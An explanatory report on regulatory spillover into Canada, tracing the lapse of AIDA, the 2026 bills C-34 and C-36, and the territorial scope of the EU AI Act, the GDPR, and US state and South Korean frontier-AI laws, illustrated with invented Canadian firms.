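# How foreign AI rules reach countries without their own: Canada and the evidence for regulatory spillover

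## The routes by which foreign rules arrive, and why Canada is the test case

Regulatory spillover occurs when one jurisdiction's rules change conduct or law in another, whether or not those rules legally apply there. Discussion of AI spillover centres on the European Union, which adopted a general regulation, the EU AI Act, in 2024, and on the United States, where state legislatures have written much of the law. Many smaller countries have no general AI statute, but their companies sell software to Europeans and Americans, and their residents use chatbots and office tools that foreign firms designed with other regulators in mind.

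Canada has about 41 million people, a sizeable AI industry and close trading ties with both of the larger markets, but no general AI law. The government introduced one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 and has not been replaced. The Canadian chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, was written by lawyers at Baker McKenzie and describes what remains as a patchwork of older statutes, regulators' guidance and court decisions.

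### Reach, spillover and the two routes

A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to people or firms outside the territory of the state that made it. The laws of smaller markets can have this reach too. In 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal accepted that the province's privacy law could apply to Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped images of faces from public websites. According to Chambers, the court relied on the company's real and substantial connection to the province, even though Clearview was foreign and had already stopped operating in Canada.

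A court can read a statute to settle whether it reaches a foreign firm, but whether the law changes anything abroad is a question of cause and effect. A statute may bind an overseas company that has never heard of it and never hears from the regulator, in which case there is reach but no spillover. Conversely, a company may redesign its product for every customer in the world because of a rule that protects customers in only one market, and the law then affects people it does not cover.

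The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the worldwide spread of EU rules through the pull of the EU market. In the de facto effect, firms apply a foreign rule in markets where no law requires it. In the de jure effect, a government writes a foreign rule into its own law. Suppose the EU requires chatbot companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. If a company shows the same notice to a user in Winnipeg, that is the de facto effect, and the company can drop the notice in Canada whenever it likes. If Parliament in Ottawa then copies the requirement into a Canadian statute, that is the de jure effect, and a Canadian regulator could make the company keep the notice.

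Foreign rules arrive by the export route when they bind a domestic firm because it sells in the foreign market or because customers there use its output. Croptimistic, a company in Saskatoon, makes data-driven soil maps that show farmers where to use more or less fertilizer. According to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, farms in Canada, the United States, Australia and South Africa use its technology. In the other three countries, Croptimistic has to meet whatever local rules cover such a product, and the Canadian government has no say in them. A soil map probably attracts few duties specific to AI. Legislators are more concerned with products such as software for ranking job applicants, and the EU AI Act sets out when it covers a Canadian firm that sells such software to European employers. The general advice in Chambers is that Canadian organisations "operating in or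 targeting" Europe may fall under European AI and privacy requirements, and that the same holds for American states.

Foreign rules arrive by the import route when people at home use products that a foreign supplier built to follow those rules. A student in Halifax who asks an American company's chatbot for help with an essay isn't exporting anything, and no European or American regulator is responsible for her. But the company may have tested its model or labelled its output to satisfy a regulator elsewhere. If it offers everyone the same version, she gets the benefit of that work, along with any restrictions that came with it. She has no legal claim to that version, and the company could make a different one for Canada at any time.

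Who pays for compliance and who is protected depends on the route. When a Canadian firm exports, it pays to comply and its foreign customers get the protection, although Canadian customers may get it too if the firm finds it simpler to run one version. When Canadians use an imported product, a foreign firm has paid to comply with a law from outside Canada. Many companies are on both routes, such as a Toronto firm that builds its product on an American model and sells it in Germany.

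### Bill C-27 and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The federal government introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, on 16 June 2022. The bill combined a consumer privacy act, an act to create a tribunal for privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the country's first proposed federal law specific to AI. An earlier attempt at the privacy portion, Bill C-11 of November 2020, had died in 2021 when Parliament dissolved. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* called AIDA's framework "the first step towards a new regulatory system" and said that AI systems must be safe and respect Canadians' values.

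The Act's main duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, and the bill as tabled left the criteria for that category to later regulations. The AI Safety Gov Tracker's *Bill C-27* entry lists the factors that were to guide those criteria: the potential for harm to health and safety, effects on human rights, the scale of use, the severity of the possible harm, and how far users could opt out. Most of these factors would presumably have weighed against including a spam filter. A system that screens job or loan applicants could have qualified, since it affects people's rights and applicants can seldom opt out.

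Teresa Scassa, Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa, later summarised the duties in testimony to a parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca. AIDA would have imposed "ex ante" duties, which apply before anything goes wrong, on the parties that build, supply and run an AI system. Those parties would have had to identify and reduce risks, keep documentation and tell the public something about the system. The bill defined "harm" as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Diffuse damage, such as damage to an election, would have fitted this definition badly because the listed harms are all injuries to particular people.

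An AI and Data Commissioner would have helped administer the Act from within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, which also promotes the AI sector. For breaches of the main duties, the bill set fines of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of a company's gross global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to C$25 million or 5 per cent for the most serious offences, such as making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, if it then did. Individuals who committed those offences could have gone to prison.

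Critics complained most about how much the bill left open. In a Commons debate recorded on openparliament.ca, one member read out a researcher's comparison with the European proposal. The researcher wrote that both laws took a risk-based approach, but that AIDA was "far less prescriptive" and quite short, with much left for later. Companies could not tell whether the Act would cover their products, and members of Parliament could not tell what they were voting for. The usual defence of such drafting is that AI changes faster than statutes do, and that a government can amend regulations without returning to Parliament. That is a good reason for leaving technical standards to regulation, but a weaker one for leaving out the definition on which the whole Act depended.

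Critics also objected to the exclusion of government. AIDA did not apply to federal government institutions, or to products and services under the control of the defence minister or the intelligence agencies, even though decisions about benefits, immigration and policing are among the most consequential that software can influence. A third complaint was the lack of consultation. On 30 November 2023 the House debated a motion to split Bill C-27 so that its privacy provisions could go ahead alone. According to the summary on openparliament.ca (2023), Conservative members argued that AIDA was weak and outdated, that it lacked consultation, and that it might delay privacy reforms the country needed. Liberal members accused the Conservatives of obstruction the same day. There was some partisanship on both sides, but the complaint that the bill was outdated had a factual basis. OpenAI released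 ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the government tabled AIDA, and the original text had no provisions written for such systems.

The bill also matched poorly with the laws of Canada's partners. Canada proposed to regulate "high-impact" systems, while the EU used the term "high-risk", so a firm selling in both places would have had to classify its product twice under definitions that might not agree. The government accepted at least part of this criticism. In late November 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, wrote to the Commons industry committee with the full text of his proposed amendments. They covered high-impact systems, international alignment, obligations along the chain of companies that build and supply AI, general-purpose systems, and a clearer and stronger role for the Commissioner.

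Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up version of the bill, shows roughly how much the text would have changed. A system would have counted as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be placed within the Act's categories. The amendments also defined a general-purpose system as one designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including some not contemplated during its development. That definition fits the models behind modern chatbots quite well. If Parliament had adopted the amendments in the name of international alignment, they might have counted as a modest case of the de jure effect, depending on how much of the wording came from foreign law.

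Parliament never adopted them. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament at the request of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, which ended the session and caused unfinished government bills to lapse. Bill C-27 died on the Order Paper that day, and the industry committee's study of it ceased (Gowling WLG, 2026).

### What stands in its place

The instrument closest to AIDA in subject is a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. The federal government issued the code in September 2023, while Bill C-27 was still before the House. It sets out high-level principles for developing, managing and using these systems, and in 2025 the government added an implementation guide for managers, with advice on safety protocols, accountability and human oversight. Companies choose whether to sign,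 and signatories that break the code face no penalty under it. It is therefore soft law, a term for declarations, principles and codes that state norms but carry no legal penalty. Chambers treats such documents as practical benchmarks, which seems fair, because a company's lawyers can compare its practices with them even though a customer harmed by the company cannot sue on them.

Older statutes do carry penalties and remedies, and they apply to AI without mentioning it. Human rights law forbids discriminatory outcomes based on protected characteristics, so an employer whose hiring software disadvantages applicants by race or sex can face a complaint however the software was designed. Competition law covers both "AI-washing", which means exaggerating what a product's AI can do, and algorithms that help rivals coordinate prices. Under the federal private-sector privacy statute, the Personal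 Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the Privacy Commissioner can investigate the use of personal data in AI systems and recommend changes. In January 2026 the Commissioner opened an investigation into a social media platform's generative AI tools, to find out whether the platform had obtained consent to use people's images and personal information in deepfakes. Ontario and Quebec have added some AI-related duties in employment and privacy law.

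*Moffatt v Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024, shows that general law can provide a remedy without an AI statute. A chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal found Air Canada responsible for negligent misrepresentation, on ordinary principles that would have applied equally to a mistaken web page. But the remedy came after the harm and went only to that customer, and the decision did not oblige other companies to test their chatbots beforehand. AIDA would have added preventive duties, at least for systems that met the high-impact threshold.

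Canada does have preventive AI rules in a few areas. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal institutions when software makes, or contributes meaningfully to, an administrative decision about a person. Departments may have to publish an impact assessment, give notice and an explanation to the people affected, test the system and keep a human review process. So the federal government, which had exempted itself from AIDA, now works under more specific AI rules than most Canadian companies do. In May 2027, a guideline on model risk that covers machine-learning models will take effect for banks and other federally regulated financial institutions. Canada has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and auditors can certify companies against it. The standard is another way for foreign norms to enter Canadian practice, though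 it is not spillover in the sense used here because a standards body is not a jurisdiction.

In February 2026 the government published a summary of its consultations on a new national strategy. Baker McKenzie lawyers writing in Chambers in May thought the summary pointed towards new rules on safety evaluation, adversarial testing, traceability and the division of liability among AI companies, and possibly towards another bill like C-27. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, and its legislative programme was narrower. In the chapter on protecting Canadians, the government promised to modernise consumer privacy law and introduce online safety laws. For AI systems themselves, it chose measures other than legislation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which does research and has no enforcement powers, is to receive $50 million to track emerging risks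 and evaluate models. A "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme is meant to help buyers recognise trustworthy products, and the government will also work on watermarks for AI-generated content.

Two parts of the strategy bear on foreign rules. The first is renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme, which the government justifies partly by "global market access", a benefit to exporters. The second is its account of Canada's dependence on other countries. More than 3,500 Canadian firms develop AI, and the strategy counts one Canadian company among the "handful" in the world that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, so most such models come from abroad. Canadian organisations also rely on foreign providers for much of their computing infrastructure, and AI chips are made almost entirely abroad. The strategy describes Canada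 as "over-exposed to foreign economic and political powers" and responds mostly with investment in domestic computing capacity and partnerships with allies. These measures may reduce the dependence over time, but they will not determine which safety rules apply to the foreign products Canadians use in the meantime.

### The privacy and online safety bills of June 2026

The two promised bills followed within days. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes them as part of a burst of digital policy at the end of the parliamentary sitting.

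Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, came first, on 10 June. Most of the public argument has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill also covers AI chatbot services. The Government of Canada's backgrounder (2026) sets out three duties. Operators of chatbots and social media would both have to act responsibly, by assessing and reducing the risk that users meet harmful content, and to protect children through safer design. The third duty, to make certain content inaccessible, would apply only to social media services, as would the age limit on accounts. All regulated services would have to prepare a Digital Safety Plan explaining how they identify and address risks, and a new Digital Safety Commission would audit them.

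The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill calls for chatbots to have crisis intervention protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence. According to the law firm BLG (2026), companies could face administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, and penal sanctions of up to $20 million or 5 per cent, whichever is greater in each case. Most of the large chatbot companies are American, so in practice Canadian law would also reach companies abroad. On the matters the bill covers, the student in Halifax would no longer depend on protections that a company had built for users elsewhere.

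C-34 has drawn the same complaint as AIDA. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet or to a commission that does not yet exist (*Regulator First, Rules Later*, 2026). Government members have defended the approach, and one claimed in debate that settling every issue in the text would produce a bill of 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible (*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). A better argument, in the government's backgrounder, is that powers to regulate let the regime adapt to new technology and new harms. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill was an important first step whose effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. Still, C-34 is more specific about its targets than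 AIDA was, since its text names chatbots and seven categories of harmful content.

The House began second-reading debate on 21 October 2026 and sent the bill to its heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) contains Geist's opening remarks to the committee, which again raised the matters left to regulation. By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and the committee was to turn to amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments succeed. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) judged in June that the changes were probably several years away even if Parliament moved quickly, because the regulations still had to follow.

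Bill C-36, which AI minister Evan Solomon tabled on 15 June, is the government's third attempt to replace the private-sector part of PIPEDA. It would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, recognise privacy as a fundamental right, and move oversight of companies from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The maximum penalties match those in AIDA: $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, and $25 million or 5 per cent for certain offences. The bill contains no successor to AIDA, as Gowling WLG's analysis points out.

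C-36 covers AI through its rules on personal data. Organisations would have to disclose their use of automated decision systems, as they would have under C-27, although the new bill adjusts the threshold for this duty, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. The government also intends the law to cover inappropriate "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses a profile of a customer to set that customer's price. These provisions would matter to a bank that scores loan applications or a shop that personalises its prices. They would do much less to address AI systems whose dangers are unrelated to personal information, such as a model that can help someone break into a computer network.

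C-36 has moved more slowly than C-34. The Parliament of Canada's record for *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) shows that the bill remained at second reading over the summer, with no debate held. It was still there on 19 September, two days before the House was due to return, when Rijo (2026) wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the autumn session would determine the bill's outcome. It appears to have been at the same stage in early December. Even if it passes quickly, it will probably not take effect until about 2030, according to an estimate by Geist cited in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

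### Frontier models, and other countries in Canada's position

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have tabled any bill on frontier models. C-34 covers chatbots as a service, and its official summary mentions no duty on developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. In September Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026), after Carney had raised the idea of an international board with other leaders. In November Solomon called Canadians' safety the "number one priority" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*, 2026). Canadian policy on these models currently consists of the Safety Institute's evaluations, the voluntary code and cooperation with the companies, so any binding rule written specifically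 for the models' developers has to come from another jurisdiction.

Canada is a useful test case because it has no AI statute of its own. When a company documents its risks in a country that has one, it is hard to tell whether the domestic law or a foreign one is the reason. In Canada the domestic explanation is weaker but still possible, so good practice at a Canadian company does not by itself show spillover. A firm in Montreal that writes a risk assessment may be preparing for European customers, but it may also be following the voluntary code, guarding against a privacy complaint, or preparing for a Canadian law that it expects to come back in some form.

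Other mid-sized countries, such as Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland, share much of this position. Their home markets are far smaller than those of the EU or the United States, their software firms need foreign customers, and their populations rely heavily on American AI products. A government in that situation can pass its own law, copy someone else's or wait, but its exporters face foreign rules whichever it chooses.

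## What the laws themselves say about conduct abroad

A Canadian company with customers abroad has to find out which foreign laws apply to it, starting with each law's scope clause. This clause lists whom the law binds and what connection they need to the territory. It is reliable evidence of how far a legislature claims its law applies, but not of what companies do.

### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

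The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or pays someone else to, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The Act distinguishes general-purpose models from systems, which are the products people use, such as a chatbot built on one of those models. Article 2 sets out when the Act applies to providers and deployers (current wording at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*).

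Limb (a) covers any provider, wherever it is located, that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market or puts a system into service in the EU. A provider places a system or model on the market when it first makes it available there, whether or not it charges. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system directly to a deployer for first use, or begins using the system itself, in the EU.

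Product safety law has long worked this way. A Canadian toymaker that sells in France, for example, has to meet European toy standards. But because the test is where the product is sold, a German company that sells a system only in Canada appears to fall outside limb (a). A Canadian hospital or bank therefore can't assume that a European product complies with the Act.

Limb (b) covers deployers in the EU. It imposes nothing directly on a Canadian supplier, but a bank in Madrid that uses Canadian software has its own duties and may need information from the supplier to meet them. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) calls this contractual exposure and lists procurement questionnaires, audit clauses and indemnities among its forms. Such terms can bind a supplier that the Act doesn't cover, in which case the supplier answers for a breach to its customer, not to a European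 regulator.

Limb (c) extends furthest, covering providers and deployers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and the system that produces it need never enter the EU. In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, Bartylla compares the provision to a long-arm statute, a law that gives authority over outsiders, and points out that the provision covers AI systems but not general-purpose models.

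The remaining categories cover importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their own product, the EU representatives of foreign providers, and affected people in the EU. According to Okoro and Radeljić, a company may also take on a provider's responsibilities if it puts its name on another company's system, modifies the system substantially or changes its intended purpose. A Canadian reseller that rebrands an American product for European customers could therefore take on a provider's duties.

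Article 2 has several exemptions:

- The Act does not apply to systems that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption extends to a foreign system whose output serves only those purposes in the EU.
- Systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research are exempt. So is research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.
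- People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.
- Foreign public authorities are exempt when they use AI under agreements with the EU on law enforcement or judicial cooperation, if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.
- Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

The list has no general exemption for small companies or for companies with few European customers.

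A foreign provider may also need an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that accepts a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* calls this a key mechanism for enforcing the Act abroad. Article 22 requires a representative for high-risk systems and Article 54 for general-purpose models, except open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. Under Article 22, the provider must make the appointment before making a system available on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether a provider covered only by limb (c) has to appoint anyone.

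### Dates and penalties

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and AI for robot-assisted surgery as examples. The CV software falls under the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The surgical AI is high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates.

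These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, a date many articles still give, including Okoro and Radeljić's study of October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

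| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
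| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as surgical robots |

Older products have more time to comply. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. A high-risk system that reaches the EU market before its deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A software company that redesigns its product every few months may therefore benefit little from this exemption.

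Article 99 sets the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities false information. Large companies are subject to whichever of the two amounts is higher, and small and medium-sized ones to whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extend the lower amount to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms, except for banned practices. Providers of general-purpose models face a separate maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher. Because the percentages are based on worldwide turnover, a Canadian firm's sales in Canada can increase the maximum fine it faces in Europe.

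The amendments also widened the role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It can demand information and access to these systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses. Its officials may enter only business premises "located in the Union". So the AI Office can require a company based entirely in Toronto to hand over documents, but the regulation gives it no power to search the company's offices.

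### The GDPR's narrower test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, also reaches companies abroad. Article 3 applies first to organisations with an establishment in the EU, such as a branch office, when they process personal data in the context of that establishment's activities. The processing can take place anywhere. A Canadian bank with a branch in Paris can't avoid the regulation by keeping the branch's customer records on a server in Montreal.

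The GDPR applies to an organisation with no European establishment if it offers goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU, or if it monitors their behaviour there, as an advertising company does when it tracks which websites they visit. The first condition requires evidence that the organisation intends to serve people in the EU. A Winnipeg bookshop would probably meet it by listing prices in euros and offering delivery to Amsterdam, but not just by having a website that Dutch readers can open.

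The GDPR's reach therefore depends mainly on what the company itself has done, while that of limb (c) of the AI Act depends on where a result ends up. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (Hickman and Harper, 2024) describes the GDPR's test for foreign organisations as "reasonably tightly focused" and the AI Act's as much broader.

### How far the "output" limb extends

Limb (c) exists to prevent avoidance of the Act. Without it, a European company could send personal data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor run a high-risk system there, and receive the results without anyone having to comply. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of an EU company that hires a contractor in a third country to help recruit staff. The contractor's system has to meet the Act's requirements. The paper also notes that this is difficult for developers, who have to anticipate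 during development whether anyone will use the results in the EU.

Hickman and Harper object that the wording covers far more than this. They imagine a British design company that uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco. The customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On a literal reading, the company is now a deployer whose output is used in the EU, though it neither knew of nor intended that use. Even a contract forbidding use in the EU wouldn't keep the company outside the Act, because the customer could break it.

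Making a logo isn't a high-risk use, so the designer in the example would have to do little more than help its staff understand AI. The problem is more serious for the developer of a high-risk system, who could acquire many duties because of something a customer did.

The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading. Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, but Article 2 contains no such condition. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not override its articles, so it is uncertain how much the word "intended" can narrow limb (c). Bartylla thinks an intent requirement would change little in practice. Developers usually don't care where the output goes, so the relevant intent would have to be the user's, and users generally know where they are using a result.

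Bartylla proposes a different test, in three steps:

1. If a system controls a physical environment, such as the temperature of a server farm, its output is used where that environment is.
2. If another EU law already covers the activity and addresses similar risks, as the GDPR or discrimination law often does, that law's territorial scope decides the matter.
3. In the few remaining cases, the output is used where the affected person is.

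The second step would bring much of limb (c) back towards the GDPR's test. That would be more predictable for foreign firms and consistent with how carefully EU legislators set the limits of those other laws. The main difficulty is that limb (c) doesn't refer to any of those laws. Bartylla adds that it would be disproportionate to hold a provider responsible if it had done everything reasonable to prevent use in the EU, such as building warnings into the system. A court need not adopt these scholarly proposals. In October 2026 Okoro and Radeljić still listed the meaning of "used" among the questions requiring careful interpretation.

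International law gives some support to both sides. A state may normally regulate conduct on its own territory, and a sale to a customer in Germany takes place at least partly in Germany, so limb (a) is fairly easy to justify. Justifying limb (c) depends more on the effects principle, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad that has sufficient effects at home. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted jurisdiction over foreign conduct whose immediate and substantial effects in the EU were foreseeable. A Canadian contractor that sends a German employer a ranked list of applicants would probably meet that standard. The logo designer probably would not, because nobody could have foreseen the office in France.

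Authority to make a rule is also separate from authority to enforce it. However broad its statute, a state can't send inspectors into another country without that country's consent. AI World, summarising work by Czerniawski (2024), describes the GDPR and the AI Act as taking a "destination approach", in which jurisdiction depends on where an effect or output lands. Such laws will often apply to companies with nothing in the EU for a regulator to inspect or seize.

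### American states and South Korea

American state laws on the most advanced models determine who is covered mainly by size. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as persons that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than US$500 million in revenue in the previous year.

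Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with making weapons or loss of control. Civil penalties are capped at US$1 million per violation, and the penalty clause mentions only large developers. By comparison, a company with US$10 billion in revenue could face a fine of about US$300 million for breaching the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

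SB 53 has no clause that limits it to developers or models in California. Read literally, it would cover a Toronto company that had never had a Californian user. A court would be unlikely to apply it to that company, since California courts generally presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. A foreign developer that offers its model to Californians would have a much weaker argument against being covered.

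New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, explicitly limits its scope to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying includes making a model available to a third party, so the law covers a foreign developer with customers in New York. The thresholds match California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to US$3 million after a first violation. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

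MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the territorial clause could protect the law against challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause. This constitutional doctrine stops US states from discriminating against commerce from elsewhere or burdening it excessively. It still allows some laws that have effects outside the state. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states.

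Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and applies to large frontier developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028. An audit would burden a foreign developer more than publishing a document would, because outsiders would have to examine what the company does.

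Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, explicitly adopts the effects principle, applying the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Act imposes duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, transparency duties for generative AI, and safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A foreign company without a Korean office needs a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. The Act's stated reach is about as broad as that of the EU's law, but its penalties are far smaller.

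### Three Canadian cases

The following companies are invented, but their situations are ordinary ones.

**A hiring-software firm with one German client.** A Calgary firm licenses software that ranks job applicants. All its customers are Canadian except one, a manufacturer in Stuttgart. Supplying the software to that one customer puts a system into service in the EU, which is enough to make the firm a provider under limb (a). The manufacturer is a deployer under limb (b). The firm's high-risk duties, including appointing an EU representative, begin on 2 December 2027, but it can defer them for longer if it leaves the design of its present version unchanged.

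If the firm has annual turnover of €8 million, its maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules would be 3 per cent of turnover, or €240,000, because small companies face the lower of the two ceilings. If the software infers applicants' emotions from video interviews, the firm should already have removed that feature for its German client. The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace has applied since February 2025, and the Commission treats recruitment as part of the workplace for this purpose.

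The firm might instead keep the software in Calgary, rank the applicants itself and email the list to Stuttgart. It would then come under limb (c), in almost exactly the situation recital 22 describes. A harder case is a Canadian customer that uses the software at its head office to fill a job in Berlin. Bartylla calls this "AI-offshoring". The software firm could owe the duties of a high-risk provider because of the Berlin job, even if it knows nothing about it.

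US frontier-model laws don't apply to the Calgary firm because it hasn't trained a model anywhere near the required size. If it builds its product on an American company's model, that company is responsible for the model and the Calgary firm is responsible for the system.

A Winnipeg company makes software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and only hospitals in Manitoba use it. The software would probably be high-risk under the AI Act if the company sold it in Europe, because EU law regulates it as a medical device. But none of the conditions in Article 2 of the AI Act is met, because the company hasn't placed the software on the EU market, the hospitals are in Canada, and doctors use the results there. The patient's nationality doesn't matter either, so treating a German tourist in Winnipeg wouldn't trigger the AI Act or, ordinarily, the GDPR.

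The position could change if the hospital sent night-time scans, with the software's markings, to a radiologist in Ireland. Read literally, limb (c) could then cover both the hospital and the software company, because the radiologist would be using the output in the EU. Article 2 doesn't settle whether the output is used where the radiologist reads it or where the patient receives treatment. Without such an arrangement, these patients have to rely for protection on Canadian law on medical devices, health privacy and negligence.

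**A Toronto model developer** has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it worldwide. It placed the model on the EU market in March 2026, so limb (a) applies and its duties began on the day of release. It must have an EU representative and keep technical documentation. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", which adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum in this case is €15 million, because that is more than 3 per cent of the US$300 million the company earned last year.

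Copyright is an unusual part of the claim because copyright law is normally territorial, so Canadian law would ordinarily govern copying done in Toronto. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Recital 106 adds that this should apply wherever the training took place. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points to the tension between regulating models on the EU market and attempting to reach training elsewhere. A provider may have to honour an opt-out that had no legal force where it did the copying.

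In California, the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a catastrophic-risk framework. The same will be true in New York from January 2027 if customers there can use the model. If the company's revenue passes US$500 million, it would have to meet the fuller requirements in both states the following year. In South Korea, the model is large enough that the safety duties apply if the company serves Korean users, and the company may also need a representative there.

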